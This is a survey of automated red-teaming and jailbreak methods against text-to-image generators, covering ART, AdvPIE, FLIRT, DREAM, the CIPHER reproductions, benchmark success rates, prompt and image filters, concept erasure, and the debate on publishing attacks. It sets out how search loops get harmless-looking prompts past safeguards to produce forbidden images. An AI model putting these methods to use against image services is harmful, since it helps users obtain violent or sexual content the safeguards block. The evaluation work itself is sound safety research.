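Testers usually count a prompt as a fault if any of the several images generated from it is harmful. If a prompt gives a harmful image 5% of the time, a test with three images per prompt has a 14% chance of finding the fault, and a test with five has a 23% chance. Attack success rates are therefore not comparable between tests that use different numbers of images per prompt. Rare faults still matter on a large service. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026), people create 4 billion images a week with its products, so a fault that affected one image in a million would appear 4,000 times a week.

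### Accidents and deliberate misuse

The choice of $\mathcal{C}$ depends on the purpose of the test. If the purpose is to find out whether ordinary, harmless-looking prompts lead to harmful images, the test allows only prompts that a text checker classifies as harmless. The prompt check can do little to prevent harmful images found this way, since the wording contains nothing it would block, so the generator's training or the image check has to prevent them.

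The other purpose is to find out whether a determined user could obtain forbidden images. This test allows a much wider range of prompts, including open requests for harmful content. Li and colleagues use "jailbreaking" for methods that start from a known, rejected request and alter it to get past the safeguards, and "red-teaming" for a broader exploration that can reveal unexpected failures.

### Testing harmless-looking prompts with ART

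*ART* (2024) introduced an automatic test for the first purpose. It divides the work between three kinds of model:

- The Writer, a language model, writes the prompts.
- The Guide, a vision-language model, looks at the latest prompt and its image, then advises the Writer how to bring the image closer to a chosen category of harm.
- The Judges, a group of detectors, decide afterwards which prompts and images were harmful.

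The Writer starts with a category such as violence or hate, some related keywords, and a plain request for a picture of a cat. It then revises the prompt after each piece of advice. To prepare the Writer and the Guide, the researchers collected about 15,600 prompts from Lexica that text detectors had classed as harmless but whose images an image detector had flagged.

The researchers ran five conversations of 50 rounds for each of seven categories, which gave 255 prompts per category, including the first prompt of each conversation. Four detectors checked the text of each prompt. The generator made five images from every prompt that passed, and six detectors checked the images. A prompt counted as a success if it passed the text check and at least one of its five images was harmful. The table shows the results for Stable Diffusion 1.5.

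| Source of the prompts | Prompts | Text judged harmless | Text judged harmless, but a harmful image appeared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday captions from MSCOCO | 255 | 97.3% | 6.3% |
| Curiosity, a writer trained by reinforcement learning | 255 | 90.6% | 44.3% |
| Groot, which rewrites unsafe prompts | 231 | 43.7% | 30.3% |
| ART | 1,785 | 87.6% | 56.3% |

ART's success rate ranged from 48.6% for sexual content to 72.5% for violence. It was 57.9% on Stable Diffusion 2.1 and 63.3% on Stable Diffusion XL. The comparison with Groot is less fair than the others because Groot's prompts came from an earlier paper and were written for DALL-E 3 and Midjourney.

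These rates don't show how often an ordinary user would see a harmful image, since the Writer's prompts were meant to produce one. The everyday captions are closer to normal use, and *ART* attributes most of their 6.3% rate to oversensitive detectors. Results also varied widely between detectors. For the violence prompts, one flagged 400 images and Stable Diffusion's own safety filter flagged 24. Some detectors were trained on labels supplied mostly by North Americans, and others on labels from three researchers from Asia.

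The main experiments tested the generators without any filters, so they did not measure the safety of a complete system with filters. *ART* reports case studies on DALL-E 3 and Midjourney, where harmless-looking prompts also led to some unsafe images. The Guide could examine only one image at a time and kept no record of earlier rounds.

### Feedback on both the text and the image

Ma, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Red Teaming for Implicit Vulnerabilities of Text-to-Image Models*, address the same question with a method called AdvPIE. It uses two models without training either. The policy model, LLaVA-1.6, writes prompts, and the judge model, Gemma3-4B, evaluates each prompt and its image separately. For both, the judge returns a safe or unsafe label, a harm score from −1 to 1, the category of harm and a written reason. The combined score is

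$$s = 0.8\,s_{\text{image}} - 0.2\,s_{\text{text}}$$

so the search does best with a harmful image from harmless text. If the image scores 0.5 and the text −0.5, the total is 0.5. If the text also scores 0.5, the total falls to 0.3.

The policy model also receives a list of the earlier prompts that produced the most harmful images, and feedback on whether the latest image was more harmful than the one before. AdvPIE adjusts the policy model's choice of words according to each word's average score so far, and penalises repetition.

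The test covered 11 categories of harm. GPT-4o wrote 30 safe starting prompts for each category, and every method refined them for 20 rounds with three images per round. That makes up to 6,600 prompts and 19,800 images for each generator. A prompt counted as a success if OpenAI's text moderation tool passed it and an image judge flagged at least one of its images. On a commercial service, the prompt had to get past the service's own moderation instead.

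Ma and colleagues report results from three automatic image judges. For the four downloadable generators, three trained annotators also checked 220 prompt-image pairs per method, judging whether the prompt looked harmless and whether the image was harmful. The table gives AdvPIE's success rates as percentages.

| Generator | Gemma3-4B | LLaVA Guard | Google SafeSearch | Majority of annotators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
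| Safe Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 30.5 | 24.7 | 0.1 | 11.5 |
| Safe Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 32.5 | 23.6 | 0.6 | 15.0 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 57.8 | 45.4 | 1.7 | 12.0 |
| FLUX.1-schnell | 58.7 | 49.6 | 1.2 | 11.0 |
| Stable Diffusion's commercial service | 50.5 | 38.0 | 1.2 | – |

AdvPIE did better than ART, Groot and an adapted version of FLIRT in 13 of the 15 automatic comparisons, with one tie and one loss. It also came first on all four generators when judged by a majority of annotators.

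How often these attacks succeed is much less certain than AdvPIE's lead over other methods. SafeSearch detects only a few kinds of harm, which helps explain its low figures. Gemma3-4B guided the search as well as judging the images, so images that exploit its mistakes may inflate its figures. All three annotators agreed on a success in only 1.5% to 3.0% of cases, while at least one saw a success in 33.5% to 37.0%. Some of the paper's example prompts describe frightening or gory scenes, so a prompt that passes a text filter isn't necessarily harmless in the ordinary sense.

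The judges also disagreed about how the generators compared. By Gemma3-4B's ratings, the two generators without safety training failed nearly twice as often as the two with it, but the annotators found no such difference. The two sets of failure rates are not directly comparable, because the annotators rated single images, while for Gemma3-4B one harmful image out of three counted as a failure. But this doesn't explain why the annotators found no difference between the generators.

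In an ablation on one category with Safe Stable Diffusion 2.1, the success rate under Gemma3-4B was 37.7% for the full method and 27.3% without the structured feedback. Removing only the two comparisons lowered it to 21.8%, which was worse than giving no feedback. Without comparisons between prompts that worked and those that didn't, the judge's written reasons therefore seem to have been of little use to the policy model, or even misleading. In a longer run, the success rate kept rising for about 250 rounds, so the 20-round main test probably missed many faults.

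### Why test from the outside?

An outside researcher can run a black-box search on a closed service, and a developer can repeat it after any part of the system changes. The search also tests the system's layers together, which matters because the final check may still catch an image that the generator should not have made.

Even a developer with full access may prefer gradient-free search, because computing gradients through the generator takes memory and, as Li and colleagues note, a keyword filter has no gradient. An earlier gradient-based method also needed about 30 minutes to find a single prompt.

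A refusal gives the search very little information because it returns no image for the critic to score. A prompt that almost produced a fault may receive the same refusal as one that never could have, so the search can face the same flat-score problem as ordinary prompt search. A closed service often doesn't reveal which layer caused the refusal or why, though its developer can look this up. AdvPIE assumes that a refused prompt was too explicit, but the image check may have caused the refusal instead.

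A well-guarded system refuses or corrects nearly everything, so the search has few successes to learn from. After checking the automatic judges against human labels, Kharlapenko, Bratchikov and colleagues (2026) found in *RISE* that several earlier methods almost never succeeded on such systems.

A refusal is also a fault if the request was acceptable. Amazon (2025) uses automated red-teaming of its Nova models to look for false refusals as well as harmful output. Without this check, a system that refused every request would get a perfect safety score.

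### Many faults or many copies of one?

A search that only maximises its success rate may find one fault and repeat it. A developer learns little more from a thousand versions of that fault than from the first, and fixing it could leave all the others in place. Li and colleagues cite evidence that training a generator to resist a moderate number of varied prompts often protects it against many similar ones, so testers don't need to find every fault.

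*FLIRT* (Mehrabi, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) measured this conflict between success and variety. A language model writes a new prompt based on a few examples, the generator makes an image from it, and two detectors check whether the image is unsafe. If it is, the new prompt can replace one of the examples and influence the next prompt. People write the first examples to produce unsafe images, so FLIRT is better suited to testing deliberate misuse than accidents.

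The researchers compared several rules for replacing the examples, with 1,000 rounds for each of three starting sets. Their baseline first generates 1,000 prompts, samples examples from them according to score, and then generates 1,000 more. The table shows the percentage of prompts that succeeded and the percentage that were unique.

| Rule | Stable Diffusion 1.4: success | Stable Diffusion 1.4: unique | Medium Safe Stable Diffusion: success | Medium Safe Stable Diffusion: unique |
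|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline without a continuing loop | 33.6 | 97.8 | 23.9 | 98.7 |
| Replace the oldest example | 54.2 | 40.3 | 54.7 | 66.8 |
| Replace the newest example | 63.1 | 94.2 | 49.8 | 96.8 |
| Keep the examples with the highest harm scores | 85.2 | 57.1 | 90.8 | 30.8 |
| Replace the newest, usually only if the score improves | 69.7 | 97.3 | 56.3 | 95.1 |

Keeping the highest-scoring examples gave the most successes, but on the safer generator fewer than a third of the prompts were unique. With a different language model and another safety-trained generator, the same rule had an 86.6% success rate, but only 3.9% of the prompts were unique, or about 39 in a run of 1,000.

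Mehrabi and colleagues addressed this by adding variety to the score for a set of examples $X$:

$$\text{Score}(X) = O_{\text{harm}}(X) + \lambda\,O_{\text{variety}}(X)$$

The second term is larger when the examples differ more in meaning, as measured by embedding similarity. Raising $\lambda$ produced more varied prompts but fewer successes. A tester can therefore choose how to balance variety against success rate, for example by accepting fewer successes early on to find more kinds of fault.

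They also tested the effect of detector mistakes. With 5% of the detectors' verdicts reversed at random, the highest-score rule succeeded 89.0% of the time, and with 20% reversed it succeeded 77.6% of the time. It remained the most successful rule. But these errors were random, and a detector that always mistakes red paint for blood could still misdirect the whole search.

Amazon has since adapted FLIRT for its own testing. Human testers supply the starting prompts for each category, and successful prompts become examples for the next round. The company also runs the test in several languages and over multi-turn conversations, which could reveal faults that a search limited to single English prompts would miss.

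### Learning a distribution of faults

FLIRT carries successful examples from one round to the next, but many searches start again for every prompt and discard what they learned. They may then rediscover the same fault repeatedly. DREAM, the method of Li and colleagues, trains a language model to write a whole range of test prompts instead. In simplified form, training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\big[h(x)\big] - \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{sim}(x,x')\big] - \frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \pi(x)\big]$$

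Here $x$ and $x'$ are prompts from the model, $h$ is the harm score of the resulting image, and $\mathrm{sim}$ is the similarity in meaning between two prompts. $\pi(x)$ is the probability that the model writes $x$, and $\lambda$ and $\beta$ set the balance between the terms. The second term penalises prompts that resemble each other. The third discourages the model from repeatedly writing the same few prompts.

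The harm score measures how closely the image matches a written description of the harm, so it can register small improvements that a yes-or-no verdict would miss. Training uses a version of SPSA, the finite-difference method that compares scores after small changes in opposite directions. It changes the weights of the language model that writes the prompts, so the image system still receives ordinary text. To reduce noise, the program averages several estimates in the early steps and later combines new estimates with old ones.

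Training took about 12 hours on A100 graphics processors, and the model could then write any number of prompts without further searching. The researchers evaluated 1,024 prompts for each target, with three images per prompt. For sexual content on Stable Diffusion 1.5, the table shows both success and the average similarity between prompts. Lower similarity means more variety.

| Source of the prompts | Success | Average similarity |
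|---|---|---|
| I2P, a collection of human-written prompts | 51.5% | 0.49 |
| ART | 14.9% | 0.48 |
| FLIRT | 91.8% | 0.77 |
| DREAM | 92.2% | 0.50 |

FLIRT and DREAM had almost the same success rate, but DREAM's prompts were about as varied as the human-written ones. Thirty volunteers also rated the variety of DREAM's prompts as similar to that of human-written collections. ART's success rate was low here, compared with 56.3% in its own tests, which shows how much such figures depend on the categories, judges and number of images.

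Average similarity between prompts is an imperfect measure of the variety of faults, because it includes prompts that exposed no fault. A method could score well by generating many unrelated prompts, even if they exposed only one kind of fault. Measuring variety among the successful prompts alone, and grouping those that seem to share a cause, would be more informative.

Variety also differs from coverage, which is the share of all faults that a test has found. Nobody knows the total number of faults, so testers can't calculate this share. They can instead choose a list of harm categories in advance and report the results for each, as *ART* does with seven categories and OpenAI with nine. This shows which categories the test included, but a category with no recorded faults may still contain some.

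## What have safety tests found, and what do defences change?

Published success rates for automated attacks on image generators range from almost zero to 100%. Much of this variation comes from differences between the tests, so studies that run several methods under the same conditions are the most useful.

### Eleven attacks, rebuilt and rerun

In *CIPHER*, Sheng, Sun and colleagues (2026) had AI agents rebuild 11 published attack methods from their papers and any public code. The agents first repeated each paper's experiment on a version of Stable Diffusion. They then ran ten methods on the same 200 requests, mostly for sexual images. Each method kept its own search settings, but only one final image per request counted. GPT-4o judged that image without seeing the prompt, and refusals and technical errors counted as failures. The table gives success rates as percentages.

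| Method | Own test: published | Own test: reproduced | Common test: Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | SDXL | GPT-image-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SneakyPrompt | 100 | 100 | 53.0 | 54.7 | 58.6 | 0.0 |
| MMA-Diffusion | 54.2 | 50.0 | 60.3 | 59.7 | 52.7 | 0.8 |
| DACA | 30.0 | 28.3 | 94.5 | 95.0 | 96.7 | 2.4 |
| Ring-A-Bell | 93.7 | 90.5 | 49.7 | 50.3 | 60.2 | 3.1 |
| JPA | 90.9 | 91.1 | 49.7 | 50.0 | 53.0 | 3.3 |
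| JailFuzzer | 100 | 100 | 50.3 | 55.2 | 67.4 | 1.1 |
| HTS | 81.5 | 89.4 | 64.1 | 64.1 | 75.7 | 2.7 |
| DiffZOO | 59.0 | 59.6 | 63.0 | 59.1 | 66.9 | 0.0 |
| PGJ | 100 | 92.8 | 63.5 | 69.6 | 86.7 | 0.0 |
| Low-Effort | 71.5 | 71.8 | 62.2 | 63.1 | 91.1 | 1.9 |
| R2A | 90.0 | 79.1 | – | – | – | – |

The reproduced rates differed from the published ones by an average of 3.3 percentage points. The average was 1.4 points for the seven methods with public code and 6.6 for the four without. The largest gap, 10.9 points, arose because the original researchers had not released their trained model. Sheng and colleagues left that method out of the common test.

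The close match should be treated with some caution because the procedure favours agreement, even though the rules forbade the agents to change the attack or tune its settings. If a reproduced rate was too far from the published one, the agents looked for software faults and kept a repair only if the new rate was at least as close as before.

In the common test, every method succeeded on about half or more of the requests with the three downloadable generators. None succeeded on more than 3.3% of requests (about six) with GPT-image-2. The test did not include the unaltered requests, so it doesn't show how often the downloadable generators would have produced such images anyway.

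The rates also differed greatly between the two kinds of test, even on the same generator. On Stable Diffusion 1.4, one method's rate rose from 28.3% in its own test to 94.5% in the common one, and another's fell from 100% to 53.0%. The 100% was the share of images that got past a filter, and some of those images were too distorted or ambiguous for GPT-4o to call harmful.

### The same attacks behind two checks

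*JailbreakDiffBench* (Jin, Weng and colleagues, 2025) tested five of these methods on seven downloadable generators with two added safeguards. GPT-4o-mini checked each prompt, and an image classifier, Multihead Detector, checked each picture. GPT-4o then judged which of the remaining images were harmful, and people reviewed its verdicts. The 400 forbidden requests covered harms including violence, hate and disinformation. The table shows the lowest and highest rates across the seven generators.

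| Method | Got past both checks | Got past both checks, and people confirmed harm |
|---|---|---|
| SneakyPrompt | 6.75–8.25% | 6.25–8.25% |
| MMA-Diffusion | 4.25–5.25% | 4.00–5.00% |
| PGJ | 49.75–52.25% | 1.25–5.50% |
| DACA | 54.00–58.50% | 4.25–8.00% |
| Ring-A-Bell | 0.50–0.75% | 0–0.50% |

Two methods got more than half of their prompts past both checks, but most of the resulting images were harmless. Judged by bypasses alone, these methods would look about seven times as successful as SneakyPrompt, but people confirmed harm about as often as they did for SneakyPrompt, or less often.

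On Stable Diffusion 1.5, the most successful method reached 95.0% in CIPHER's common test and 8.0% in Jin and colleagues' human-verified results. The two checks probably explain much of the difference, though the requests also differed. Jin and colleagues' best human-verified result on two newer generators was 8.25%, a difference of one prompt, which hardly supports their description of the older generators as more vulnerable.

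### Why success rates differ

The number of tries can change a result completely. Suppose each try has a 5% chance of producing a forbidden image. The chance of at least one success in 20 independent tries is

$$1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 0.64$$

so the same service could appear to fail 5% or 64% of the time. The formula assumes that every request has the same chance. If 5% of requests always succeed and the rest never do, 20 tries still give 5%. A test therefore needs to report how often each request succeeded, as well as the overall average.

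Tests also differ on whether the image has to match the forbidden request. Jin and colleagues require a match in their formal definition of a successful attack, but they leave this condition out of their success rate and report matching separately. For most combinations of method and generator, fewer than half of the images matched. A tester can ignore mismatches when checking whether the system ever shows something harmful, but they matter more when checking whether a user can obtain a particular forbidden picture.

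Some of the test prompts may not be harmful. Jin and colleagues had people relabel I2P, the human-written prompt collection used as a baseline for DREAM, and these annotators classed 36.3% of its prompts as safe or irrelevant. Five of the 11 experiments that CIPHER repeated used I2P. People also disagree about how to label images. Kharlapenko and colleagues found that chance-corrected agreement between annotators was 0.46 to 0.57 for nudity and 0.24 to 0.38 for violence, self-injury, hate and suicide.

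Automatic judges can miss violations or flag acceptable images. On DALL-E 3 images, Kharlapenko and colleagues found that a widely used nudity detector caught only 8% of the violations that people had confirmed. Another common judge caught 79%, but only 35% of the images it flagged were real violations. When they rescored the output of two attack methods with a judge they had checked against human labels, one method's success rate fell from 100% to zero and the other's fell from 73.3% to 6.7%.

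An attack's measured success rate also depends on how well the tester implements it, so a low rate can be due to poor programming. Sheng and colleagues had their agents rebuild a twelfth method four times, each time with more code from earlier reproductions to draw on. Its measured success rose from 45.3% to 57.0%, although the published method and the target stayed the same.

Attacks usually succeed less often against a commercial service than against a bare generator, but services vary. In a safety report on seven recent models, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026) rated 60.0% of Nano Banana Pro's responses to a standard set of harmful prompts as safe, and 47.9% of Seedream 4.5's. With adversarial prompts, designed to get round the models' protections, the rate was slightly lower for Nano Banana Pro, at 54.0%, and far lower for Seedream, at 19.7%.

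The low rates on GPT-Image-2 also reflect the age of the attacks. Kharlapenko and colleagues designed a new search for well-guarded services and allowed three images per prompt. The search succeeded on up to 13% of prompts across DALL-E 3, Nano Banana 2 and GPT-Image-2. Members of the research team checked the results themselves, which is a weakness, but the study shows that a service can resist older attacks and still be unsafe.

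### Checks on prompts and images

A prompt check can search for forbidden words or try to classify the request by its meaning. Jin and colleagues tested both kinds on 3,750 harmful prompts, 2,000 adversarial ones and 10,000 harmless ones from DiffusionDB. They tested image checks on about 11,400 generated images.

| Check | Harmful items caught | Harmless items flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt: word list | 15.6% | 1.6% |
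| Prompt: OpenAI's moderation tool | 43.8% | 0.1% |
| Prompt: Google's moderation tool | 75.9% | 9.6% |
| Prompt: GPT-4o-mini | 84.0% | 13.8% |
| Prompt: GPT-4o-mini with examples | 76.6% | 6.7% |
| Prompt: GPT-4o | 90.8% | 54.8% |
| Image: OpenAI's moderation tool | 4.0% | 0.3% |
| Image: Multihead Detector | 53.5% | 4.2% |
| Image: GPT-4o | 86.4% | 2.9% |

Some of the low catch rates arose because the test included types of harm that the tool wasn't designed to detect. OpenAI's text tool caught only 5.1% of the copyright prompts and 15.6% of the disinformation prompts.

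False alarms matter because most requests are harmless. Suppose 100 of 10,000 requests are harmful. At the rates in the table, GPT-4o-mini would stop 84 harmful requests and refuse about 1,360 harmless ones. GPT-4o's image check would catch 86 harmful images and block about 290 harmless ones, but the service would first have to generate all the images.

A check on meaning makes nonsense wording useless to an attacker. Jin and colleagues think this is why Ring-A-Bell, whose prompts contain random-looking tokens, almost never got through. A search can still find ordinary wording that passes, but the image may then be harmless too. An image check rejects a forbidden picture even if the prompt looks harmless.

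OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) reports that 3,112 adversarial prompts led the generator to produce 685 forbidden images in the ordinary mode. The image check would have caught 87.3% of these and the prompt check 77.2%. Together they would have caught 96.1%, leaving 27 images. If the checks' errors were independent, both would miss 12.7% × 22.8%, or 2.9%, about 20 images. The difference is small, but it suggests that some cases are hard for both.

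Letting a model refuse more requests can raise the rate of wrongful refusals by more than it lowers the rate of unsafe results. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑4o System Card* (2025) reports a test in which the chat model could refuse requests, on top of the other safeguards. The share of results that were not unsafe rose from 95.5% to 97.1%, while the share without a wrongful refusal fell from 94.1% to 85.6%.

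### Changing what the generator will draw

Developers can also try to remove a forbidden concept from the generator's weights. A search then gets a picture instead of a refusal, but the picture's harm score may stay low whatever the prompt's wording. This helps with downloadable models, because a user can delete a separate filter more easily than undo a change to the weights. However, even harmless fine-tuning can weaken the protection.

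Jin and colleagues note that removing a concept may leave some harmful content behind or reduce image quality. *Comprehensive Evaluation and Analysis for NSFW Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) therefore tests whether the forbidden concept is gone, whether adversarial prompts can bring it back, and whether unrelated concepts survive. A generator that can no longer draw nudity might also be worse at drawing classical statues or medical diagrams. This failure wouldn't appear in a count of refusals, because the user still gets a picture.

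Safety training makes the generator more likely to produce safe images. *Responsible Diffusion* (2025) describes SafetyDPO, which applies preference training to pairs of harmful and safe images. The same kind of training can be used on a prompt rewriter. SafetyDPO trains small add-ons separately, then merges them into one model.

OpenAI tested Images 2.0 in its ordinary mode and in a thinking mode, which reasons before it draws and has learned to turn unsafe requests into safe ones. Thinking mode produced forbidden images in 6.7% of attempts, compared with 22.0% in the ordinary mode. But the prompt and image checks would have caught only 87.5% of the forbidden images from thinking mode, compared with 96.1% of those from the ordinary mode, perhaps because the training had removed the obvious cases and left the difficult ones. The final rates were therefore almost the same, with unsafe images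 getting through in 0.8% of attempts in thinking mode and 0.9% in the ordinary mode.

Such a system gives a search neither a clear refusal nor the target image. If the model misinterprets a user's legitimate request, the user may get an altered picture without being told.

### Limiting queries and watching accounts

A limit on queries lowers an attacker's chance of success by allowing fewer tries. Kharlapenko and colleagues' method used 2,500 image requests in each run to find good strategies, and 1,500 more to apply them. If a service allowed each account 50 images a day, one account would need 80 days to make those 4,000 requests.

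An attacker could use several accounts, or practise on a downloadable generator and submit only the finished prompts. The second option may work badly against a strict service. Kharlapenko and colleagues trained an attacking model against a generator with lenient moderation, and 13.0% of the images were violations. The rate fell to zero when they tightened the moderation threshold without changing the generator.

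A query limit also slows legitimate searches. RATTPO can use 1,600 images to improve one prompt, which would take 32 days under the same limit.

A service can also look for accounts that send many versions of a refused request. This would work well against searches that make small changes to a starting prompt. Kharlapenko and colleagues tested one method that mostly repeated or recombined pieces of its human-written starting prompts, which should make its requests fairly easy to group. Their own search varied its wording more and would probably be harder to spot. Automatic suspension would be risky, because someone repeatedly rephrasing a harmless request that the service wrongly refused could look much like an attacker.

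OpenAI reports that it monitors Images 2.0 for repeated misuse related to biological weapons, using both automated systems and human reviewers, and sometimes suspends accounts. OpenAI doesn't publish how many attacks this stops or how many innocent users it affects.

### What OpenAI's system cards report

The September 2026 card for Images 2.5 compares versions of the product on the same prompts. Unsafe images got through for 1.64% of prompts with Images 2.0, 1.09% with GPT-Image-2.5-Sunburst and 1.41% with Flare. OpenAI found none of these differences statistically significant. For requests about wrongdoing, the rates were slightly higher with the two new models, at 2.86% and 3.27%, than with Images 2.0, at 2.45%, though this could be chance.

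The April card reported a rate of 0.9% for Images 2.0. The later figure of 1.64% comes from a different evaluation, so the two can't be compared directly, and the increase doesn't show that the product became less safe.

The cards also cover some rare but severe risks. For Images 2.0, OpenAI asked an expert to examine generated diagrams about dangerous biological substances. The expert judged a few of them accurate enough that they might help a novice, so OpenAI applied stricter safeguards to the whole product.

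The cards for Images 2.0 and 2.5 show that few unsafe images got through. Unlike the 2025 addendum, they give no rate of wrongly refused requests, so readers can't tell how many harmless images the system blocked to achieve that result.

### Should researchers publish attack methods?

The first argument for publication is that developers can't fix a weakness they don't know about, and public attention may get a faster response than a private report. In June 2026, the security company Mindgard described a way to make ChatGPT produce graphic violent and sexualised images. According to Malwarebytes, OpenAI had apparently not responded to the report Mindgard sent in May. IBTimes UK (2026) reports that OpenAI added protections after the BBC contacted it.

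Publication also lets other researchers check the claims. Kharlapenko and colleagues had to rebuild the methods to show that some high success rates came from poor judges. CIPHER's errors were larger for methods without public code, which shows that secrecy makes such checks harder.

The main argument against publication is that attackers can use what is published. CIPHER strengthens this argument because its agents took an average of 13 minutes to turn a paper into a working program, across the nine methods that Sheng and colleagues timed. The agents also reproduced one method that had no public code to within 0.3 points of its published rate. Withholding code therefore gives little protection if the paper explains the method fully.

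The risk of publishing an attack method also depends on the target. A company can change its service after a warning, but nobody can recall copies of a downloadable generator. But someone running an unfiltered generator at home may not need a sophisticated attack to get a forbidden image. Publishing a method probably adds the most risk when it works on a well-guarded service that the company has not yet repaired.

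Researchers have made different compromises about what to release. Jin and colleagues release their labelled prompts and evaluation procedure. Sheng and colleagues plan to publish their testing framework, but remove dangerous parts of the attack programs or restrict them to verified academics. Kharlapenko and colleagues coordinate with the affected companies before publication. They plan to release their test pipeline and some judging criteria, but withhold the criteria for hate and suicide, along with the strategies, prompts and unsafe images. Other researchers could then check how the team measured success, but would have to run a new search to confirm the 13%.
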